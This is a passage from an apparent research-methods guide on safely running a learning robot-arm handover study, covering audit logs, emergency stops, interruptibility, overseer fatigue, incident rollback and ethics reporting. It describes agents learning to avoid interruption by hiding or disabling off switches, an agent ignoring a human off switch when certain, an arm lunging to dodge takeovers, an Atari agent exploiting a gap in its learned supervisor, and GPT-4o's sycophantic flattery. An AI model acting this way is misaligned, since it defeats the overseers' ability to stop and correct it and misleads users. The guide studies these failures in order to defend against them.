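An intact hash chain proves that nobody has changed the record since the team deposited the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with. In the sample log in Winfield and colleagues' draft, a command to run has the same timestamp as a command to halt eight records earlier, presumably because someone copied the line and forgot to change the time. A hash chain would have preserved that mistake, as it would the wrong consent version or an invented participant.

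Liu notes that neither a valid chain nor an exact replay can prove that the recorder was honest. *SciCheck* (2026) describes an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, in which a team logs its checkpoints and the data used between them, and a checker repeats part of the training to see whether the results match. Other researchers later found ways to forge logs that passed this check and took less work to produce than honest training.

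*SciCheck* requires a trainer to use a single Merkle root to commit to all the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and keeps only the segments later drawn for checking. It also screens every submission with a statistical test that needs no checkpoints. These measures should make forgery harder, but an insider can still enter false answers even when the training itself is run correctly.

The chain also doesn't reveal entries that were never recorded. If the logging software crashes for ten minutes, the chain continues from the last entry when the software restarts. The team can look for gaps by comparing the log with records it doesn't control. For instance, if the recruitment platform shows thirty completed sessions of 200 comparisons, the log should contain 6,000 arrival entries. Participants' receipts offer a similar check.

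A log records the order of events but not their causes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that the ethical black box would let investigators discover exactly why a robot had made a wrong decision. That was plausible for the robots it described, which had a separate component for ethical reasoning whose steps the box could record. But a learned policy may contain nothing more readable than thousands of numbers. Ojewale and colleagues claim only that an audit trail can establish what happened and in what order, and that people still have to work out the causes.

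### The replay test

The team can find out whether its log is detailed enough by trying to rebuild a checkpoint from it:

1. Someone who did not run the training picks a checkpoint at random.
2. A second person receives the log, the records it refers to, the software and an earlier checkpoint, but no help from the people who did the training.
3. That person checks the chain against the deposited hash.
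4. They load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training, using the same answers with the same weights in the same order.
5. They hash the result and compare it with the hash in the log.

If the two hashes match, the log contains everything needed to repeat that piece of training. If they don't, the hashes before and after each update show where the rebuilt agent first differed from the original, which usually indicates what information is missing.

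Most teams would probably fail at their first attempt to reproduce a training run from the log, because the answers alone do not determine the result. *Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) lists what else has to match. The learner processes data in small batches, so the log needs the order of the examples, the boundaries between batches, the seed for the random numbers and the size of each learning step. The checkpoint also has to include the record of recent updates stored by the optimizer, the part of the learner that adjusts the model. The hardware and software versions matter too, because different machines can round numbers differently.

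With all of this in place, X rebuilt a language model with 2.8 billion parameters bit for bit. The extra records took up 4.1 megabytes, versus 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint. Repeating the training took about 53 minutes, the same as the original run. X used one graphics processor and did not test training spread over several, so a large company might find exact replay much harder.

An early version of Liu's test only checked whether replaying an agent's recorded actions gave similar overall statistics, which can hide differences in individual steps. Liu replaced it with a check that every step matched exactly. The log also caused false alarms at first because its hashes included a counter and a label that didn't affect learning, so identical training runs produced different hashes. To avoid similar false alarms, the handover team should hash only the checkpoint's contents, not the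 file's name or date.

In the laboratory, the team can test only the learning, by feeding the recorded ratings, takeovers and sensor readings back into the learner and checking whether the same policy results. The team can't repeat the session itself. Liu could restart a simulated world from the same point, but a real arm never moves in exactly the same way twice, and a participant's surprise can't be reproduced on request.

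Withdrawals also complicate the test. Once a participant's answers are deleted, nobody can rebuild the checkpoints that used them. X's method instead leaves her places in the sequence empty and repeats the training from the first gap, which produces an agent that never learned from her answers. This saves little time if her answers are scattered. If 200 of them are spread at random through one pass of training, the team will probably have to repeat about 99.5% of the work, because the first answer comes so early.

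The team should therefore run the replay test before it deletes anything, and log the result. A trial run with invented answers before recruitment would be even better, because the team may be unable to recover a seed or software version that it didn't record during the real training.

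## Stopping or taking over the agent

An audit log can help explain why a robot arm hit someone, but to prevent the injury, a person has to be able to override the arm while it is moving. The handover team should plan separately for a participant ending her session, a person taking over the arm's movements and a researcher halting its learning, because each action leaves something else running.

### Who holds each power

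| Override | Who can use it | What it does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the session | The participant, or any researcher in the room | Stops the arm and the flow of new signals | Learning from earlier signals |
| Takeover | The participant, or a trained researcher | Lets a person choose the arm's movements for a time | The session and the learning |
| Halting learning | The research team | Keeps the policy as it is | The arm's movements, including harmful ones |

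A robot arm's policy can keep changing while the arm is stopped. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), one graphics processor ran a real robot arm while another trained the policy and sent over new versions at intervals. If a participant stops such an arm for five minutes to calm down, it may move differently when she restarts it. The team should therefore freeze the policy whenever anyone stops the arm, and tell the participant before loading a new version.

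When people disagree about whether the agent should stop, it should always stop. Neither a participant who wants to stop it nor a researcher who sees danger has to persuade the other, but both must agree before it restarts. Anyone who helps run the training should be able to halt the learning, but only the person responsible for the study should be able to resume it. A participant can't halt the learning for everyone, though she can tell the team not to train on her takeovers.

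Disagreements about steering are more dangerous because two people could send the arm conflicting commands. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the main safety standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218-1), lists a "single point of control" among its safety functions. In the laboratory, this should mean that nobody can move the arm from a laptop while a participant is guiding it by hand, but the stop must still work from everywhere.

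### Why the stop must bypass the policy

The arm's stop should act directly on the motors, so that nothing the policy does can prevent it. If the team instead trained the arm to stop on command, the stop would depend on the same software that might be failing. The program could freeze or misinterpret the command, or training could have made the policy less likely to respond to it.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard (ISO 13850), gives emergency stops the same aim on every kind of machine. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override all other functions. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. People should also be able to press the button without having to consider what will happen. The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review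 in October 2025.

The 2025 robot standard has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. A safeguard can trigger a protective stop, for example when a sensor detects a person too close. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the normal stop is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The handover team can give participants a pause button for breaks, but nobody should criticise a frightened person for pressing the emergency stop.

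According to The Robot Report, the new edition also includes safety requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document. It doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, but ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that its principles can be used for them. A university laboratory can therefore use it as a benchmark even where it isn't binding.

Stopping a robot can itself hurt someone. A gripper that opens when it loses power may drop a cup of hot tea in the participant's lap, and one that locks may trap her finger. ISO's emergency-stop standard requires that a stop create no additional hazards and not interfere with the release of trapped people. The gripper should therefore keep hold of the cup when the power is off, but a person should still be able to open the gripper by hand.

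### How far the arm moves before it stops

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a participant at 0.25 metres per second. She takes 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, and the system takes another 0.1 seconds to respond. During those 0.9 seconds the arm travels 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 metres, or 22.5 centimetres. If it was 10 centimetres away when the problem began, it will hit her before it starts to brake.

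To stay within 10 centimetres, the arm must move more slowly than 0.10/0.9, or about 0.11 metres per second. Braking lowers the limit further. If v is the speed and a is how quickly the arm slows down, then:

distance = v × (human delay + system delay) + v²/(2a)

If a is 1 metre per second squared, the limit is about 0.105 metres per second. The arm covers most of the distance during the human delay. A sensor that triggered a protective stop within 0.1 seconds would raise the limit to about 0.36 metres per second. In the earlier example, most of the five laboratory participants wanted the arm to approach at 0.25 metres per second or faster. The team can't safely offer them that if the only protection is a person pressing a button.

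A sensor can't keep the arm away from someone it is supposed to reach, so in the last few centimetres of a handover the team has to limit the arm's speed and force enough that contact doesn't hurt. ISO's emergency-stop standard likewise allows the stop button only as an addition to other safeguards.

### How overrides distort learning

An agent that learns while people interrupt it may learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to at most 0.5, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors.

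Their definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached at time t. Let V*_t be the expected future reward of the best possible policy if nobody ever interrupts again, and V_t the expected future reward of the agent's own policy under the same condition. In the stronger version of the definition, the agent is safely interruptible if:

V*_t - V_t → 0 as t → ∞

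The agent may have learned from a history full of interruptions, but in the long run its own policy must be as good as if it would never be interrupted again. This must hold with probability 1, whatever rule decides when to interrupt and whatever the agent has to do when interrupted.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, in which r is the reward just received, s' the next situation and γ a discount on later rewards:

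Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s',a') over all actions a'

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s',a'), where a' is the action actually taken next

Suppose the arm earns 10 points for completing a handover and 6 for putting the cup on a table. Each time it reaches out, there is a 50% chance that someone stops it, in which case it earns 0. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values reaching out at 10, because its target uses the best next action even when a person prevented it. Sarsa's target uses the action actually taken, so it values reaching out at 5, the average of 10 and 0. The Sarsa arm therefore learns to put the cup on the table. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with "Safe Sarsa", which draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy instead of using the action forced by the interruption.

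*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result from interruptions to any case where the agent carries out a different action from the one its policy selected. Langlois and Everitt show that one version of Sarsa ends up ignoring interruptions just as Q-learning does. Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning learns about a different one, so this difference, which researchers had suspected was what mattered, doesn't settle whether a method ignores interruptions. Methods that only compare policies by total reward, such as evolution strategies, can learn to avoid interruptions, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling the off switch in advance.

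Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because an agent that treats every change to its actions as irrelevant won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to drones that have incomplete information about their surroundings.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are less useful to the handover team than they seem. They assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent visits infinitely often. They also let the button fail occasionally, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, because an agent that people always interrupt at the same point never learns what happens next. An emergency stop has to work every time, so the arm should train in simulation on the situations that interruptions keep it from reaching.

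Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. In the handover study, the reward comes from people's ratings, and if people give low scores to handovers that somebody stopped, even Q-learning will avoid those handovers. The team should label interrupted handovers rather than delete them all, because deleting them would remove many of the most frightening ones. It should also record both the action the policy chose and the one the arm carried out, and keep the effects of the stop out of the rating.

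### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility can at best make an agent indifferent to being stopped. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, shows when an agent would do better by letting a person decide. In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the arm's software estimates a 60% chance that the participant wants a handover, which would then be worth 10. If she doesn't want it, the handover is worth -10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the participant always decides correctly, letting her choose is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she prevents every unwanted handover. In general, with U as the value of the action to the person:

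E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. The agent gains by leaving the switch to her whenever it is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be trying to achieve what the person wants and be uncertain about what that is. The person must know what she wants and decide accordingly, and waiting for her must not reduce the agent's payoff. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 - 10e, so the agent does better by acting at once when e is above 40%. If the agent is certain that she wants the handover, it does better to ignore her when there is even a small chance that she will choose wrongly.

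An ordinary reward model gives each handover a single score, and the policy treats that score as certain. The game is therefore a good reason to build agents that track their uncertainty, but it is not a reason for the handover team to omit a hardware stop.

### Learning from takeovers

A takeover contains information about what the arm should have done, and methods differ in how they use it. In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over and the policy learns to copy what the person did. HIL-SERL adds the corrections to its training data but also learns from whether the task succeeded, so the policy can improve on the person's movements. Mo and colleagues compared these methods and others on a real arm, then measured how often each trained policy succeeded without help:

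| Method | How it uses a takeover | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's movements | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the data for learning from success | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Learns from success but stays close to a policy that copies the person | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Treats the person's action as preferred to the arm's | 100% | 70% | 68% |

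The researchers designed OHP-RL themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Their most useful result for the handover study comes from a second test on the sandbag task, in which the operator only moved the arm away from danger instead of guiding it back towards a good path, as in the main test. The success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SILRI and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL.

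Frightened participants will mostly do what the operator did in the second test. Someone who shoves the arm away from her face shows that its movement was bad, but her shove isn't an example of a good handover. The team should treat a protective takeover as a comparison that ranks the arm's action lower, and have the arm copy only the movements that a participant says she meant as guidance.

Another approach, called RLIF, gives the agent a negative reward at the moment a person takes over, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The person's correction doesn't have to be good, so the method suits untrained participants. However, the agent may learn to prevent takeovers without becoming any safer.

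For example, suppose the arm can make a slow reach that takes two seconds or a lunge that takes 0.6 seconds. Participants want to interrupt 30% of each, but with a delay of 0.9 seconds they can't interrupt the lunges. If the arm loses 5 points for each takeover, it loses an average of 1.5 points per slow reach and none per lunge, so the penalty encourages lunging. The team should instead penalise something that doesn't depend on people's reactions, such as the arm's speed near a person or the force on her wrist.

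### Training software to take over from the supervisor

Agents often need far more practice than a person can watch. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to solve this in *Trial without Error* by training software to imitate the supervisor. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict which actions that person would have blocked. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

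In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe, while agents with no supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. Agents that received penalties but no blocking kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action sometimes rose as high as 0.3.

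Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The first Blocker worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the Blocker did not classify as a catastrophe. Deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and the retrained version cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. That rate would still be unacceptable if each death were an injury.

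The researchers also estimated how much human labour the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each observation and saw one catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. The safer the agent is at the start, the longer a person has to watch it to train the Blocker.

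Later work has tried to use people's time more efficiently. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a similar system in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger, which *UniIntervene++* also discusses, bases interventions on how new and how risky a situation is. *UniIntervene++* adds a second agent that learns when to step in, what to do and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as an external fallback. That seems wise, since the Road Runner agent found a gap in its learned supervisor without anyone training it to look for one.

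### How well people supervise

Human override only works if the person notices the problem, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A researcher who supervises handovers all afternoon has a similar job, with less to keep her alert as the arm improves.

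In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make this worse. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias). If an agent keeps asking for permission, users may stop paying attention to what they approve. Using automation also gives people less practice at the skills they need when it fails, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision can affect training, since developers commonly train these systems on human feedback. In the handover study, a tired supervisor's failure to intervene could teach the arm that a movement was acceptable.

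The position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about software and chatbots. A participant with a robot arm approaching her hand has a much stronger reason to pay attention than someone approving an agent's hundredth request to edit a file, so the evidence applies more directly to the researcher at the side of the room than to the participant.

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to carry out the required oversight, so the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the person overseeing it. He wanted institutions to show that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it.

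One reply is that supervision can work if the task suits people. Saunders and colleagues blocked catastrophes successfully, but they had slowed the games down and chosen catastrophes that were easy to see coming. Another reply is to improve the conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and designing systems that help them stay aware of what is happening. These measures are sensible, but Green demands evidence that a given supervisor will catch a given failure, and they don't provide it.

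The handover team can collect some of that evidence itself. It could change supervisors every 20 minutes and occasionally make the arm do something wrong without warning during rehearsals with a dummy. If a supervisor misses four of 20 planted faults, the team shouldn't rely on her to protect a participant.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

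The stop requirement in Article 14 fits the engineering standards well. The article's provisions on attention are much weaker, because they call for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of missed faults and no limit on how long one person may keep watch.

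In its favour, the article places the main duty on the company that designs the system and requires effective oversight, which a regulator could interpret as a demand for proof. Like the Act's logging duties, these requirements don't apply yet, and they usually won't cover the handover laboratory. A team that hopes to sell the arm should still start measuring its supervisors' performance now, because that evidence will be hard to add later.

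### A drill before the first session

The team should run this drill with a dummy in the participant's chair, and with people who didn't build the arm pressing the buttons:

| Test | What the team does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Freezes the policy software while the arm is moving, then presses stop | The arm stops every time |
| Distance | Makes the arm swerve towards the dummy without warning, 12 times for each of five people | The arm never touches the dummy |
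| Gripper | Presses stop while the arm is holding a full cup, then while it is holding a padded rod | The cup stays in the gripper, and one person can free the rod with the power off |
| Reset | Releases the button | The arm stays still until a researcher starts it |
| Conflict | Presses stop while one person guides the arm and another sends it a command | Stop overrides both |
| Learning | Halts learning, then sends ten new ratings | The policy file's hash doesn't change |
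| Record | Compares the audit log with a video of the drill | Every stop and takeover appears, with the action it replaced |

The distance test also replaces the assumed delay of 0.8 seconds with a measured one. The team should set the arm's speed for the person who responds most slowly, because a speed based on the average response would leave about half of the people unprotected. If the slowest response takes 1.4 seconds, including the system's delay, a clearance of 10 centimetres limits the arm to about 7 centimetres per second, and allowing for braking distance lowers that limit further.

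Passing 60 trials doesn't prove that the stop is reliable. If each trial had a 5% chance of failure, the stop would still pass all 60 about 5% of the time. A stop with a 14% failure rate would pass 20 trials about as often. The team therefore needs stop equipment built and tested to the safety standards, and the drill checks whether that equipment works in this room, with this gripper and these people.

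After even one failure, the team should postpone the first session until it has fixed the cause and repeated the whole drill. The team should also repeat the drill after any change to the gripper, speed limit or chair position. On the day of the session, each participant should press the red button once while the arm is moving slowly and well out of reach, so that she has used it before she needs it.

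## Freezing, rolling back and reporting after an incident

Pressing the stop button ends one bad handover, but the policy that produced it is still on the computer. Before it recruits anyone, the research team should write a plan for the hours and weeks after someone stops the arm.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a written condition under which the team must pause. Without one, people who have spent a year building a robot arm have to decide mid-session whether two frights are a coincidence. HHS guidance from 2007, which still reflects the government's general thinking, suggests that a safety monitoring plan might include such rules and specify who monitors the data and how often. It advises that the ethics board is generally not the right body to monitor the data, and that a minimal-risk study may not need a monitoring plan. The handover team should still have a plan with a stopping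 rule, because it loses little by pausing.

The team could agree to pause the study if the arm hurts anyone, however slightly, or if a participant presses the emergency stop twice in a block of ten handovers. It should check how often the second rule would pause the study needlessly. If participants stop 2% of ordinary handovers, the chance of two or more stops in a block of ten is 1.6%. Ten participants with thirty handovers each make thirty blocks, so the team has about a 39% chance of at least one needless pause. If the arm gets worse and participants stop 20% of handovers, the rule will trigger a pause within the first ten handovers 62% of the time, and within thirty 95% of the time. Detecting the problem that reliably justifies the risk of losing an afternoon to a needless pause.

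### The procedure

After an incident, the team should work in this order:

1. Freeze learning, including any answers waiting to enter the next update.
2. Make people safe, and cancel the sessions that were due to follow.
3. Preserve the record by copying the policy, reward model, log, sensor readings and video, and depositing their hashes with an outsider.
4. Find the affected checkpoints by testing saved policies on a dummy.
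5. Choose between rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and retraining.
6. Test the repaired agent.
7. Inform participants and the ethics board.
8. Decide whether to resume.

If the stop button also freezes the policy, as it should, the first two steps begin together. The team should start the seventh step before the repair is finished, because anyone at risk needs to be told immediately and the board should get a first report while the team is still investigating.

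### A fast arm after 4,200 comparisons

Suppose the team uses a single reward model, the simpler alternative to ten separate parts, and updates the arm each time answers from three more online participants have passed the two-week wait. After seven updates, the team has used 4,200 comparisons, and three of the ten people have finished their laboratory sessions.

Until now the arm has approached people at about 20 centimetres per second. In the fourth session, the first since the seventh update, it approaches at 33, just under the team's safety limit of 35. The participant presses the red button during the second handover and again during the fifth, when the cup knocks her knuckles. Both stopping rules now apply. The team freezes the learning, checks her hand, pays her in full and cancels the next session. It also suspends routine deletions to preserve the evidence.

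Next, the team runs all seven saved policies with a dummy, using the same twenty starting positions. The first six approach at 19 to 21 centimetres per second and the seventh at 33. The change therefore came with the seventh update, which added 600 answers from three people.

The log records which clips each of the three participants saw. Every participant in the study should have judged two pairs that differed only in speed, but a fault in the assignment software gave one of the three, P-26, sixty such pairs. She chose the faster clip 57 times. The other twenty participants judged 40 such pairs between them and chose the slower clip 32 times. The slower clip therefore won 35 of the 100 comparisons, which gives a score gap of -0.62, in favour of speed. Nobody noticed the fault because the team had checked only each person's share of the whole dataset, and P-26 supplied less than 5% of it.

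### Testing the suspicion

To test its suspicion, which fits the record so far, the team first rebuilds the seventh checkpoint from the log to make sure that nothing unrecorded affected the training. It then returns to the sixth checkpoint and repeats the update without P-26's answers. The slower clip now wins 32 of 40 comparisons, and the gap is 1.39. As a control, the team leaves out each of the other twenty participants in turn, repeating earlier updates where necessary. The gap stays between -0.68 and -0.59.

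Those figures describe the reward model, so the team also has to check the arm's movements. Because training involves chance, the team trains five policies with P-26's answers and five without, changing only the random seed within each group. If the arm approaches at more than 30 centimetres per second under all five policies trained with her answers, and at less than 22 under all five trained without them, the team can be fairly confident that her answers made the arm speed up.

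It can't conclude that she meant any harm. She answered the questions the software sent her, and the fault in the software was just as necessary to the result. If she had judged two pairs, as everyone else did, and chosen the faster clip both times, the slower clip would have won 32 of 42 comparisons, for a gap of 1.16, and the arm would still have favoured slow handovers.

The test also leaves only 40 answers, so the team is less sure of what people want than the new gap suggests. The true preference for slower handovers could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

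### If the participant was sincere

The team should ask P-26 about her choices without accusing her, for instance by telling her that she usually preferred the faster clip and asking why. Suppose she explains that slow handovers strain her weak shoulder. Her answers to repeated pairs are consistent, and she passed the gold questions.

In that case the team should keep her in the study, pay her as promised and record the cause as an assignment fault. It should then train on two of her speed comparisons, picked at random, so that her views on speed carry the same weight as any other participant's. The rest of her answers stay as they are.

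The team can fix the arm before it decides whether to believe her or settles her motive, because two answers about speed would do little harm even if they were hostile. It would need much better evidence to discard everything she sent, and it should do that only under the exclusion rules it wrote before the study.

An arm that moves slowly for everyone is still a poor result for P-26. The team could let each person choose a faster approach speed within the safety cap, and recruit more people with limited arm strength to find out what they need.

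### Rollback or retraining

Rolling back takes minutes and restores a policy that the team has already tested. In this case, it would also discard the other two participants' harmless answers from the seventh update. The team must also roll back the reward model and the learner's saved state, or the next round of training will use the same faulty scores and teach the arm to rush again.

Loading an old checkpoint can also restore the influence of a participant whose data the team promised to remove. If someone withdrew after the sixth update and the team retrained the arm without her data, the original sixth checkpoint is still affected by her training. The team should therefore compare the date of any checkpoint with the list of withdrawals before loading it.

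Retraining fixes the cause and keeps the good data, but the new agent is untested. The handover team can use the sixth checkpoint for rehearsals while it corrects the assignment software and retrains. If the team couldn't identify the cause, it would do better to stay with that checkpoint or end the study than to retrain on data it doesn't trust.

The repaired arm has to pass the whole safety drill again, plus a test for the failure that occurred. If the arm completes 300 handovers to a dummy without exceeding 25 centimetres per second, the team can be reasonably confident that it exceeds that speed in fewer than 1% of similar handovers. The team should also check the arm's grip and its approach to wheelchair users, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the incident. Finally, the team should add a stopping rule that would have caught this failure earlier, by requiring every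 new policy to be tested on a dummy before it is used with a person.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to make similar decisions in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Its fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

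The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It also found cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

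Several checks missed the problem:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

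OpenAI considered the testers' doubts but released the update because users in a trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was especially weak evidence because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test that could block the release of a sycophantic model.

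OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service. OpenAI was right not to wait for a full explanation, since even in its later, longer account it called its view of the causes an early assessment.

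Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the incident, so they show what it intended to do but not whether it worked.

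An incident is harder to contain in a deployed product than in a study. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, who used it for their own purposes, often for personal advice. OpenAI could not phone each of them the way the handover team can phone four laboratory participants. The team can also leave the arm off, but OpenAI had to keep its service running, so it needed an acceptable older version to switch to. Companies also seldom need an ethics board's approval, and OpenAI decided for itself when the model was fit for release, both before and after the incident.

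### Reporting to the ethics board

Section 46.108 of the Common Rule (eCFR) requires institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". The reports go to the ethics board, the institution's officials, the funding agency, and either OHRP or the equivalent office in another agency.

The regulations define neither "unanticipated problem" nor "prompt". Under the HHS guidance, a problem qualifies if it meets three conditions:

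- It is unexpected in nature, severity or frequency, given the study plan, the consent form and the people taking part.
- There is a reasonable possibility that the research caused it.
- It suggests that the research puts people at greater risk than anyone had recognised.

The incident was unexpected even though the handover team's consent form warned that the arm could move too fast, because neither the form nor the plan covered a software fault that let one person set the arm's speed. It is also reportable even though nobody was seriously injured. The guidance's examples of reportable incidents include a patient who receives ten times the planned dose of an experimental drug without detectable harm, and the theft of an unencrypted laptop with sensitive survey answers on it.

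The guidance recommends reporting a serious injury or illness to the board within a week and any other unanticipated problem within two weeks. The institution should then inform its officials, the funding agency and OHRP within a month of the board receiving the report. These deadlines are not legally binding. For more serious incidents, OHRP (2022) suggests reporting to it within days, and it accepts an initial report with a follow-up later. HHS wrote in a 2026 newsletter that it often has to ask institutions to clarify details such as who ordered a pause and whether the institution or board considered the planned fix sufficient.

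The handover team's first report could therefore read:

> On 14 May, the arm approached a participant at 33 cm/s instead of the usual 20 and knocked her knuckles with a cup. She has a slight bruise. The principal investigator, not the board, paused all sessions and froze the learning. We believe this is an unanticipated problem because a fault in our assignment software gave one online participant far too much influence over the arm's speed. We propose to correct the fault, retrain the arm, repeat the safety drill and test every new policy on a dummy. We ask the board whether these steps are sufficient. We will send a second report by 11 June.

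The reporting rules apply to non-exempt research. The team has to report the fault because it hurt someone in the laboratory half of the study, which is not exempt, even though it arose in the online half, which probably is.

### Approval before changes

Researchers must follow the approved plan until the board approves a change. The eCFR text makes one exception, for changes "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". The exception clearly covers stopping the arm, freezing its learning and cancelling a session. It probably doesn't cover loading the sixth checkpoint and inviting the next participant in, because nobody is in immediate danger once the arm is off.

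The exception covers only hazards to the subject, while the duty to report also covers risks to others. If the arm swings toward a visitor, the team should still stop it, but the original plan should include such a stop so that the team doesn't have to rely on the exception.

A robot arm that learns changes with every update, and the review board can't meet each time. The study plan should therefore set limits on those changes, such as a top speed and a maximum grip force, and list the rollbacks the team may carry out by itself. The approved plan then covers updates within those limits, and anything outside them needs approval first. The board's chair or another experienced member can approve a minor change alone, but a larger one has to go to a full meeting.

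The board can suspend or end its approval of research that has caused unexpected serious harm or has not followed the board's requirements. The person responsible for the study can decide not to resume it, but needs that approval to resume.

HHS has given notice of a forthcoming revision of the Common Rule, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan. Teams should therefore check the current text before they write their procedures.

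### When new risks require renewed consent

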